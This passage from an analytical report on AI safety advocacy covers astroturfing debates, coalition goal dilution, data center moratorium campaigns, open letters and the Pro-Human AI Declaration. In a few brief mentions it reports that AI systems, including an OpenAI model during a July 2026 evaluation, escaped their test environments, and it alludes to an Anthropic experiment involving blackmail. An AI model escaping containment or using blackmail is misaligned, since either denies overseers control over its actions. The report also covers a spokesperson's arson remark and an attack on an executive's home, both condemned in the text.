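| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative public | A plain account of a real incident, from someone local | AI company executives |
| Liberal public | A union leader or a scientist, with the executives' warnings as support | A promise that regulators will manage everything |
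| Republican lawmakers | Constituents and conservative public figures | A group whose main donors also fund Democrats |
| Democratic lawmakers | Unions and children's groups | A group that seems close to an AI company |
| Officials drafting rules | An independent specialist | An NGO that has only signed a letter |
| Journalists | A former employee with direct knowledge | A statement with no one available for interview |
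| Rights and AI ethics groups | A similar group that already works on the issue | Hinton, Bengio or a chief executive |

### The astroturfing argument

Astroturfing means making a campaign that a few people organize and fund look like a spontaneous mass movement. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that funded mobilization could make even genuine public concern about AI look astroturfed.

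Leicht's main example was that year's Senate vote on a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Ninety-nine senators voted to strike the ban after Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had channeled conservative opposition. He thought this worked because legislators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous months organizing conservatives, supporters of the ban could have traced the phone calls to those donors.

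According to Leicht, senior administration officials were already watching the links between AI safety funding and policy advocacy, and readily dismissed much of the advice they could trace to major funders. Once they learned that the same donors were paying for a movement, they might dismiss everyone who wanted regulation, including people no campaigner had contacted. Leicht also expected a movement to damage experts' reputations and drift from its original purpose.

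Supporters of organizing reply that legislators need votes, no matter who motivated the voters. Someone who learned about superintelligence from a sponsored video has the same vote as someone who read a book about it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that he expects Congress to act on AI one way or another, and thinks the organized constituencies that take part will shape the law.

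Leicht had heard this reply and found it too simple. He argued that a senator pays attention to 5,000 activists as a sign that many more people feel the same way, not to win the activists' own votes. They are a much weaker sign if donors arranged for them to be there.

The disagreement is about how much a legislator discounts organized support. Suppose a senator's office assumes that each caller represents 100 like-minded voters, so 500 spontaneous calls lead it to estimate 50,000 voters. A campaign then generates another 500 calls, and the staff find out but can't tell which calls it generated. If they now count each call as only 10 voters, their estimate falls to 10,000. If they count each as 60, it rises to 60,000 and the campaign has helped. With these invented figures, doubling the calls backfires only if the office more than halves the weight it gives each one.

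Leicht was right that opponents would make the accusation. The Inquirer reported that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of AI. But Sacks was already a committed opponent and had started his own political committee, so his remark is little evidence that undecided legislators discount the public's concern.

A researcher could test this by giving legislative staff the same letters from real constituents, telling half of the staff that a donor-funded group had helped organize them, and asking everyone to estimate how many local voters agreed. Leicht's argument would be much stronger if the estimates from the staff who were told were less than half as high as the others. A second test would compare legislators' votes in districts with and without funded organizing. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 advertising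 in five states allows a rough version of this comparison, although the institute chose the states and may have picked places where support was already growing.

Leicht's argument is probably strongest for appointed officials, who don't face election, and weakest for legislators in close races. He recommended narrower organizations that speak for a particular group, such as Encode, which speaks for young people. That may help, but an opponent can trace a youth group's donors just as easily.

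### John Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

In spring 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement. Sherman had won a Peabody Award and a national Emmy, and his podcast on AI risk had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers, according to the center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. He seemed a good choice to reach people who don't read policy papers.

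The center parted with Sherman a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". Transformer reports that the center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

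Some supporters of AI safety thought the center had given in too easily. Dirk, in *Dirk's quick takes*, wrote that it had capitulated to a pressure campaign over a prediction about how the public would react. Another commenter there argued that, whatever Sherman meant, such remarks might encourage an emotionally troubled listener to commit violence. A group that asks legislators to trust its judgment can't easily keep a spokesperson whose best-known remark is about arson, so the center was probably right to part with him.

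The Center for AI Safety's mistake was failing to find Sherman's remarks beforehand or take them seriously. His podcast, the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, had reached episode 65 by May 12, 2025. Episodes run about an hour and a quarter, so hearing them all would take some 80 hours, but searching the transcripts for words such as "burn" would take an afternoon. The Center later gave the work to Rochelle Nadhiri, a communications executive who had worked at Robinhood and Meta. She is a safer choice, but as a corporate executive she may find it harder to reach Sherman's audience.

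### The April 2026 attack

On April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

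PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said the accused had held no role in the group, attended none of its events and received no support from it. He had posted 34 messages on its Discord chat server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages before colleagues realized that investigators might need them. This was awkward to admit, but much better than leaving a reporter to discover it.

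Other groups also had links to the man or to PauseAI. Stop AI, a protest group that has used civil disobedience, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told it would, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute condemned the violence on the day of the attack. Goldman noted that the institute is PauseAI's largest funder, so a scandal at a volunteer group can quickly affect an organization that lobbies in Washington.

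Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when she had to answer questions about a man who had never joined her organization. Many people must have first heard of PauseAI because of the attack. An old union could probably have handled such questions more easily, because reporters and legislators would already have known about its other work.

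Critics blamed the groups' message as well as their forums. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI fears, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young followers even if it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. PauseAI argued that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone. Transformer pointed out that decades of dire climate warnings hadn't produced the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. The comparison is reasonable, but AI campaigners often predict catastrophe much sooner.

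The attack didn't stop PauseAI from drawing a large crowd, by its standards, to its November rally. But turnout doesn't measure how many legislators canceled a meeting or decided not to schedule one.

### Protecting credibility

A group should publish its donors and the amounts they gave before anyone asks. If officials already trace the money, the group gains little by hiding it and makes an ordinary grant look like a conspiracy. The same applies to money a group gives to others. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety, and ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's channel SciShow. Green told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which is good evidence that the sponsorship didn't buy his opinion.

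A non-violence rule should cover employees' past statements and public forums as well as protests. Someone has to be responsible for enforcing it, preserving messages and calling the police. In November 2025 Stop AI feared that one of its cofounders might be dangerous, so it notified security staff at the major AI companies and warned the public, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. A group that waits to agree on careful wording could give its warning too late.

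Experts help a group more if they agree to take calls from journalists and legislators than if they only lend their names to its website. The group should disclose who employs and funds its experts, and choose experts to suit each audience. A security engineer who can explain the Hugging Face incident may be more persuasive to a Republican office than a Turing Award winner.

Groups also need to correct their own exaggerations. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told creators that one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. He based the change on a detail in an Anthropic paper about an experiment in which nobody died. A legislator who clicks on such a title and learns this may distrust the next warning.

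Claims about expert agreement need the same care. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that messages about scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI, which may tempt campaigners to use them. PauseAI's statement on the attack cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the claim that the field's foremost experts agree in being concerned about advanced AI. Nine days after the attack, the Inquirer reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Both could be true, because an expert can be concerned without expecting extinction soon. A group should therefore name the survey or statement it relies on and say what the experts agreed to. If it gets this wrong in a briefing, it should send a correction to everyone who attended.

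## Keeping the demand intact: message control and goal dilution

A campaign that recruits partners for their credibility usually gives up some control over what it asks for. The original demand can then weaken or disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it.

### How a demand changes

Suppose a dedicated organization wants governments to stop companies from training more powerful AI systems until independent inspectors can show that people can control them. It invites a union, an environmental group and a digital rights group to join. Each partner has to explain to its members why it is spending time on AI, so each adds a demand about something they care about, such as worker retraining, water use or the right to challenge an automated decision. These demands are reasonable, and the organization will find them hard to refuse because it asked the partners to join.

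The partners then negotiate a joint text, keeping what everyone accepts and softening the rest. The rights group worries about open source models and some of the union's members build data centers, so "stop training" becomes "end reckless development", and the demand for inspectors becomes a general reference to independent oversight. More groups can sign this version, but a company could comply with it while changing very little.

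Partners can also keep everyone's conditions, as the signatories of the September 2026 moratorium call did. A long list lets a government meet only the easiest conditions and present that as its answer, even though the list looks like a stronger demand.

Once the campaign is running, its staff tend to focus on the parts they can measure, because they have to tell directors and donors what they achieved. A company can report how much water a data center uses, and a union can count retrained workers, but nobody can measure how much the danger of losing control of AI fell last year.

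Eventually the government passes a law on water or retraining, and the coalition announces a victory, which it is for most of the partners. But the companies are now training more powerful systems than they were when the campaign began, and the politicians who voted for the law may feel that they have dealt with AI.

Research on AI has a similar division, which may help explain why so many joint texts turn into lists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which has long studied harms such as injustice, and AI safety, which mostly tries to prevent dangers from more capable systems. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 32 were openly hostile, and 59 tried to connect the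 two fields' problems.

The 95.4% figure suggests that people drafting a joint letter will find few ready-made proposals that serve both sides. It's much quicker for them to put two lists of demands next to each other. The figure doesn't measure hostility, because a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss another field.

### How dedicated organizations drift

A group with no partners can still dilute its own demand, and funders can cause this without asking for any change. If a grant lasts one year and the donor wants results before renewing it, the group has a good reason to choose a demand it can win in a year. Leicht observed in 2025 that AI safety groups had focused on "low-hanging fruit" such as transparency and whistleblower protections. These measures are useful, but once a group has won several of them, its staff, donors and contacts may all expect it to keep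 working on transparency.

Members can have the same effect. If most people who join PauseAI US do so because of a local data center, the volunteers who run its chapters will increasingly be people who know and care about data centers. The national organization can keep the demand for a pause in its charter while its chapters spend their time at local planning meetings about data centers.

The need for visible wins is harder to resist, because a group can't raise money or keep volunteers for long without them. A group that counts politicians' signatures on a mild statement, as ControlAI does in Britain, could easily start treating the signatures as the goal. But ControlAI later drafted a bill for the ban it had wanted all along, so the milder request doesn't seem to have replaced the original one. Funders can check whether a group that has collected easy signatures goes back to the same politicians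 with the harder request.

### Leicht and McCoy on popular movements

Leicht thinks frontier AI is a poor subject for a popular movement, however sincere its leaders are. In his view, people commit to vague ideas and specific demands, and judge their movement by whether it wins those demands. Changing a demand can feel like betrayal and split the movement. But useful AI policy has to change often, because it depends on factors such as how competitive Chinese models are and how companies divide computing power between training models and running them. He argues that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would already have an unworkable demand.

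He also pointed out that nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still show that they are pursuing the same goal. AI campaigners have no comparable measure. Some changes that look like progress may even be harmful. Leicht's example is a company that stops releasing its most advanced models but continues to use them internally.

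He expected more popular causes to take over such a movement, including hostility to large companies and worries about discrimination or the environment. Politicians would then have less reason to pass useful safety laws, because they could satisfy the same voters with any law that regulated AI.

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety would never match AI companies' money and political influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He doubted that talk of extinction would bring hundreds of people to a protest, and expected the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He sees these issues as symptoms of the same problem, that investors and executives are gaining enormous power without accountability. He thinks people who fear extinction are fighting this too.

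Transformer supports this view with a 2025 survey by Seismic, a foundation that later signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. A ranking doesn't measure how strong each concern is, so someone could be very frightened of extinction and still put it last. The survey also predates the summer of 2026, when AI systems escaped from their test environments. Even so, a candidate would find it hard to win an election on an issue that every group of voters ranks last.

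The ranking supports Leicht's argument as much as McCoy's. If voters care least about extinction, a campaign needs allies who can offer voters something else. But when a coalition has to give something up to get a bill passed, most of its supporters will also miss the demands about extinction least.

Leicht's prediction about changing demands has held up only partly. PauseAI replaced its GPT-4 threshold with newer wording and still drew its large November crowd. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, published the month after Leicht's essay, doesn't depend on any particular model or amount of computing power, so a movement can keep that demand for years. But anyone drafting a law would still have to define superintelligence, and the definition may need to change every year.

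Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect, campaigners could also track the number and severity of reported escapes, much as road safety groups track deaths. They would have to interpret the figures carefully, because a rising count might only mean that companies are reporting more honestly, and a year with few reports wouldn't rule out a disaster in the next.

PauseAI's November rally showed that McCoy underestimated what a narrower message could do. He has a better case on legislation, since no dedicated organization has won a halt anywhere, while campaigners against data centers now have a statewide moratorium in New York. But those campaigners already wanted that moratorium, so it shows that they have power but not whether they would use it to restrain frontier AI.

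Treating the risks as effects of a single cause also has a limit. A government laboratory with strict public oversight, good wages and no billionaires could still lose control of a system it didn't understand. Making AI companies accountable would help with many of the dangers, but campaigners worried about extinction also need accountable developers to stop dangerous work.

A group deciding whether to join an alliance can roughly compare its options by multiplying each law's chance of passing by how much it would reduce frontier AI risk. If the alliance's law is ten times as likely to pass as the one the group would seek alone, joining is worthwhile as long as the alliance's law would reduce the risk by more than a tenth as much. A law that only makes companies report their water use does nothing about that risk, so no number of allies would make it worth pursuing for this purpose.

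### Evidence on broad agendas and bundled policies

In *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations* (2019), Susan Olzak and Erik Johnson followed US environmental groups over time and found that a broad agenda made a group more likely to fail. One explanation is that donors and members find it hard to tell what a group with many causes is for, and rate it below a specialist on each cause.

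By contrast, Soule and King found that specialized groups were usually less likely to survive. Survival alone isn't a good reason for a founder to choose a broad or narrow agenda. Neither study measured whether groups kept their original demands, and an organization can survive for decades by dropping them.

For *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020), Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes showed about 2,500 Americans packages of policies, varying the contents at random to estimate how much each element raised or lowered support. Climate packages were more popular when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

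This is good evidence for McCoy's claim that allies' causes can make a demand more popular. A frontier AI campaign might gain in the same way by adding protection for workers. But the researchers fixed the contents of each package, so nobody could bargain the climate policy away. In a real legislature, the popular part of a package can pass on its own. Climate policy also raises some people's bills, and social programs can compensate them directly. It's less obvious what voters would want in return for a halt to frontier AI.

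### The campaign for a moratorium on data centers

The campaign against data centers is probably the best current test of whether a popular cause can also build support for addressing frontier AI risk. In December 2025, about 230 organizations, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth US, asked Congress for a national moratorium on approving and building new data centers, in Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025).

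They listed five harms: electricity use, water use, climate change, higher electricity prices and lost jobs. They warned that tripling the number of data centers would use as much water as 18.5 million households. They also mentioned social instability and economic concentration, but not extinction or loss of control. The moratorium would last until regulations protected communities, families, health and the environment.

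By June 2026 a second letter had more than 520 signatories, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch also announced a new national coalition and quoted people from eight groups, including itself. They discussed bills, water, pollution, subsidies and the burden on poor and minority communities, but not frontier AI risk. Emily Wurth, the group's organizing director, wanted time to consider "not how, but if" the industry could operate responsibly. Her question was about data centers, though it was more radical than those many AI safety groups ask.

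Other supporters have their own reasons. Rachel Carson Council's *Tell Congress to Pause Reckless AI Data Center Expansion* argues that society should pause when it doesn't understand a new technology's consequences. That principle would suit frontier AI very well, but the environmental group applies it to power grids, water and fossil fuels. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a temporary federal halt to give states and local governments time to pass their own rules. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a national moratorium. Jersey Vindicator's *U.S. Rep. Frank Pallone backs national moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) connects his call with growing opposition to the centers' electricity and water demands.

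Senator Bernie Sanders gave the demand a different purpose. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, the sponsors presented the bill as a pause in AI development itself. The bill's findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and the call to prohibit superintelligence. Announcing the bill, Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

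The environmental groups had asked for a moratorium more than three months earlier, so from their point of view Sanders added a cause. They hadn't made a demand about frontier AI, so they had none to weaken. Food & Water Watch then left out the extinction argument when it asked its supporters to help pass the bill. The ready-made email on its *Congress* page covers water, energy bills, climate change and disrupted communities, so members of Congress can't learn from it what the senders think of superintelligence.

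| Date | Text | Main grounds | Frontier AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Food & Water Watch letter to Congress | Electricity, water, climate, prices, jobs | Absent |
| March 2026 | Sanders's U.S. Senate bill | Extinction, jobs, concentrated wealth, environment | In the findings and one condition for ending the halt |
| June 2026 | Food & Water Watch announcement of the second letter | Much the same as in December, plus subsidies and unequal burdens | Absent |
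| Late June 2026 or after | Food & Water Watch email for supporters of the bill | Water, bills, climate, communities | Absent |

New York has gone furthest, on environmental grounds alone. In June its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stops construction of large data centers for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the power grid (ABC11, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*). By early December, state lawmakers were complaining that the order was too weak, and a bill with strict regulations was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

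### Whether a data center moratorium would slow frontier AI

New York's order will probably do very little to slow frontier AI. It covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*), but a company can build the same project in another state. Legislators in 14 states have introduced restrictions, but New York's is the only statewide moratorium. Maine's legislature approved one earlier in 2026, and the governor vetoed it. If many states acted together, companies would have fewer places to go, and construction might become slower and more expensive.

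The Sanders bill would go much further, stopping new construction and upgrades at AI data centers across the US, including projects already under way. It would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move the work abroad. Frontier developers need more and more computing power, so a halt of several years would probably slow them considerably.

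It wouldn't stop them, though. Companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have, move computing power from customers to research, and find more efficient methods. Foreign developers could continue with chips made elsewhere. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) also gave the bill little chance of passing either chamber. The House version had nine cosponsors when Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

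The conditions for ending the halt matter as much as the halt. Under the bill, Congress would first have to pass laws that require government approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement and share AI companies' wealth. New data centers could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and would have to create union jobs. Approval before release would improve safety, but it would come too late for some dangers, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during an evaluation in July.

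The bill's reporting rules would also favor what officials can measure. Every quarter, the Energy Department would publish data on each data center's water use, cooling chemicals, energy use, emissions, noise levels, wages and several other items. The required data doesn't include which models a company trains there or how capable they are, so after two years Congress still couldn't tell from these reports whether AI had become more dangerous.

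Suppose companies then offered to pay for their own clean power, recycle their water and build only where residents agreed. Many of the 520 groups could accept this as most of what they had asked for, and frontier development would speed up again with less local opposition. Sanders's bill would still require product approval, so an advocate has good reason to prefer it to the environmental groups' version. Sanders has since introduced a separate bill specifically on frontier AI risk, which would ban superintelligence.

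An advocate for a frontier AI moratorium can reasonably support the data center campaign, since slower construction may gain some time. But telling a legislator that 520 organizations want to restrain frontier AI would be a mistake, because anyone in the legislator's office who read the letters would see that the organizations had asked for something else.

### Four letters with few signatories in common

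Between July and October 2026, four groups published open letters asking for more oversight of AI. Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July request for tools to slow development. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that test AI systems, set out its terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, two US think tanks, wrote *Trust Needs Evidence*. The fourth letter, published in October, was about human rights and is summarized in MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*.

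Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, compared them in November. The signatory counts below are from his comparison.

| Letter | Signatories | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
| AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 academics, civil society representatives and evaluators | Independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company |
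| *Trust Needs Evidence* | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Independent evaluation with shared international standards |
| MAP-AI | 84 academics, civil society organizations and technical experts, mostly from the global majority | Rules based on international human rights law, through several initiatives |

All four letters express concern about how quickly AI is advancing and call for some independent oversight. Pielemeier found that three also call for shared standards. Yet relatively few people or organizations signed more than one letter, and he concluded that the field badly lacks coordination. He has an interest in that conclusion, because his organization co-leads the project behind the human rights letter, and that project exists to bring such groups together. But the small overlap is a fact that campaigners should take seriously.

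If the four groups had written one letter containing only what they all accepted, they would have asked for independent oversight. They would have left out the company employees' request for ways to slow down and the rights groups' references to international human rights law. A government could then have met the demand by persuading companies to admit a few evaluators, while the companies kept training new systems as fast as before.

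Keeping the letters separate protected each demand, but it also let governments choose among them. An official who dislikes slowing down can answer the evaluators' letter and ignore the employees' letter. The groups could have reduced this problem without merging their letters, for instance by each telling officials that evaluation alone is inadequate. But an evaluator who thinks good testing is enough would refuse.

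### Safeguards for the original demand

A group should write down its minimum demand before it approaches its first partner. One page is enough to specify what must stop, who may let it restart and on what evidence, and which likely concessions would not count as success. A group that wants to restrain frontier AI might write that companies must not train more capable systems until an independent body with the power to stop them has approved the training. It might add that a law on data centers' water use would not meet this demand.

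Leicht's criticism is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of the minimum demand and put them in a separate document that staff can update as AI changes. The demand itself should still be precise. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is a useful model because it rules out evaluators owned by AI companies and payment that depends on the findings. If a partner tried to weaken a condition like that, the other partners would notice.

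Partners should agree on a right to withdraw before they publish anything together. Each should get the final text at least two working days in advance and be able to remove its name, which the coalition should then stop using within a day. A group should also decide privately what would make it leave. It would be sensible to leave if the coalition accepted a bill as a complete answer to AI when the bill didn't meet the minimum demand. Leaving will annoy partners and may please the companies, so a group shouldn't threaten it over wording it just dislikes.

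Separate statements avoid many of these arguments. An environmental group and a dedicated organization can support the same bill at a joint press conference and each hand out its own document. The environmental group then doesn't have to defend a forecast about superintelligence, and the dedicated organization doesn't have to present itself as an expert on rivers. Reporters may quote only one document, often the one about rivers. That is a drawback, but a legislator who asks what the dedicated organization wanted can still read its document.

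Finally, someone should compare partners' statements with the minimum demand every three months, using a dated table like the one for the data center campaign. The table should include emails to supporters and testimony to legislators as well as joint letters, because a partner may sign one thing and ask its members for another. For example, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which British organizations and experts sent to the prime minister on December 1, centers on three principles from a parliamentary committee: equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. If a signatory were also a partner in a moratorium campaign, the person checking would note that these principles don't include a halt and ask whether the partner had called for one elsewhere.

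If a partner leaves the demand out of one text, the advocate only needs to ask why. After six months in which nothing the partner publishes includes the demand, the group should stop counting it as a supporter of the demand, though the two may still work well together on other things. Someone outside the campaign should check the partner's texts, since staff who have spent a year winning over a partner will be inclined to read its letters generously. The same person should also check the group's own emails and funding applications for the demand.

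## Combining the two routes: coalitions, joint declarations and constituency groups

Campaigners can also combine the two routes. A dedicated organization usually brings specialists, a draft and often money, while established groups bring members and names that legislators recognize. Campaigners can arrange this in four main ways.

| Form | Set-up | Who decides | How it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
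| Joint declaration | One group drafts a text and invites others to sign | The drafter and its early partners; nobody after publication | Signatories do nothing further |
| Standing coalition | Members agree on a goal and pay for a secretariat, a small permanent staff | A steering committee of member organizations | The main funder leaves, or the threat that united the members fades |
| Grant to an established group | A dedicated group pays for a post or a project | The established group, within the grant's terms | The money ends and the work ends with it |
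| Constituency group | Founders organize one part of the public, such as parents or students | The group's own leaders and board | Opponents expose it as a front, or its members prefer another issue |

A declaration is the cheapest of these and a sensible place to start, because an advocate soon learns which signatories reply to emails. The two or three most active are good candidates for a grant or a seat on a steering committee. A secretariat of three would cost about $450,000 a year, at the same $150,000 per employee as the new group budgeted for earlier. That is worth paying only if the members have regular joint work, such as following a bill through a legislature.

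### What makes a coalition last

Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, reviewed research on why organizations join forces and what keeps them together. They identified five conditions that affect whether coalitions form: personal ties, suitable internal structures, compatible beliefs and culture, political threats or opportunities, and resources. These conditions also affect how long a coalition lasts, as do the trust and commitment that members develop by working together.

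Personal ties can determine who joins a coalition. Past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organizations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the US war in Iraq. An advocate without such ties can hire someone who has them. The participant list in *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's web page for a meeting that January, includes one institute employee who does labor outreach and another who is a liaison to US religious groups.

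A group with professional leaders and a clear division of labor can send someone to coalition meetings, while a group that makes every decision collectively may find it hard to take part. Groups that work on several issues also join coalitions more readily than single-issue groups.

How much members need to agree depends on how closely they work together. In the American clean food movement of the late 19th century, farmers feared big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drinking, and a consumers' league wanted women to protect their households. They acted together without agreeing on a reason, and their different motives helped broaden the coalition. Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) similarly concludes that single-issue coalitions may not need closely shared beliefs, and that such coalitions suit quick mobilization better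 than long-term coordination.

YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers are promoting the Center for AI Safety's pledge for a global slowdown, and they have signed it for different reasons. On the Team Human page, one cites the environment, another misinformation, and a third the AI models that escaped their test environment in July. Because they all endorsed the same demand, the center can deliver their signatures to lawmakers without reconciling those reasons.

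Political events can end a coalition as well as start one. An American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many Democrats had seen Republican leadership as the source of the problem. An AI coalition that relies on anger at one president or a few executives could also lose members after an election, even as companies kept training more powerful systems.

The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years, largely because unions provided support staff and ways to communicate. It collapsed after those resources declined and disagreements and poor communication among members weakened it. While it lasted, regular contact led member organizations to act on issues they had previously taken no position on. Advocates for frontier AI restraint hope unions will do the same, but signing a joint letter is unlikely to lead them to do so.

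Large differences in wealth between coalition partners are dangerous even when funding is steady. To win support from Greenpeace, Amnesty International and other international organizations, the Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main goal of indigenous rights and autonomy and emphasized environmental damage and economic exploitation. On frontier AI, the organization dedicated to the issue may well be the rich partner, so a small rights group could feel pressure to play down its concerns about discrimination to keep a grant.

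Van Dyke and Amos also noted that researchers have studied how coalitions form much more than whether they succeed. Their five conditions are therefore more useful for finding a coalition's weak points than for predicting whether it will get a law passed.

### How campaigners wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute convened the people who wrote the declaration. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, held a trial meeting in Manhattan and then invited about 90 political, community and intellectual leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. They met from January 26 to 28, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. The participants included conservative academics and media figures, union representatives and progressive organizers.

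According to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), participants worked on the text in several workshops, and the New Orleans meeting ratified it before the organizers finalized it. The institute wrote the preamble. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't attend but helped with the drafting after several months of conversations with Tegmark. She told Nguyen that the institute's views were remarkably similar to her union's guardrails for AI in schools.

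The least popular principle was approved by 94% of those present, so at most about five people can have opposed it. That agreement is impressive given how much the participants disagree about other things. But the institute chose the guests, and participants usually can't commit their employers to a text they approve at a meeting. The participant list includes staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but Hardin's launch announcement names neither organization as a supporter.

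The institute deliberately left out the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures program, told Nguyen that corporate views had come to dominate other events because of the companies' size and funding. Excluding the companies was reasonable, but the same concern applies to the institute, which is far richer than most of the groups it invited. It could reduce the problem by letting other signatories control any changes to the text.

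### The clause on superintelligence and the groups that signed

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty, and company accountability. One principle calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute's October 2025 statement set essentially the same conditions. The clause reads the same on the New Orleans meeting page as in the published declaration, so there is no sign that it got weaker as more groups joined.

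Two other principles would directly affect frontier AI. One rules out systems designed so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. The other requires independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. Sanders's data center bill would require approval later, before release.

Most of the remaining principles cover more familiar subjects, including chatbots that exploit children, monopolies, personal data and labels for AI-generated content. An organization can sign because of any of these. The superintelligence clause is as strict as its drafters wanted, but it is one of 33, so a signature is weak evidence that an organization cares about it.

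By early December 2026, 313 organizations and 908 individuals had signed. The individuals range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The table lists some of the best-known organizations.

| Kind of group | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Unions and union bodies | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
| Religious groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
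| Consumer, parent and family groups | Public Citizen, Parents RISE!, Institute for Family Studies |
| Political and online campaigners | Progressive Democrats of America, Ekō |
| Dedicated organizations | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI |

The religious organizations in the table are networks rather than denominations. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed the declaration as an individual. His endorsement is useful for reaching evangelicals but doesn't commit his association.

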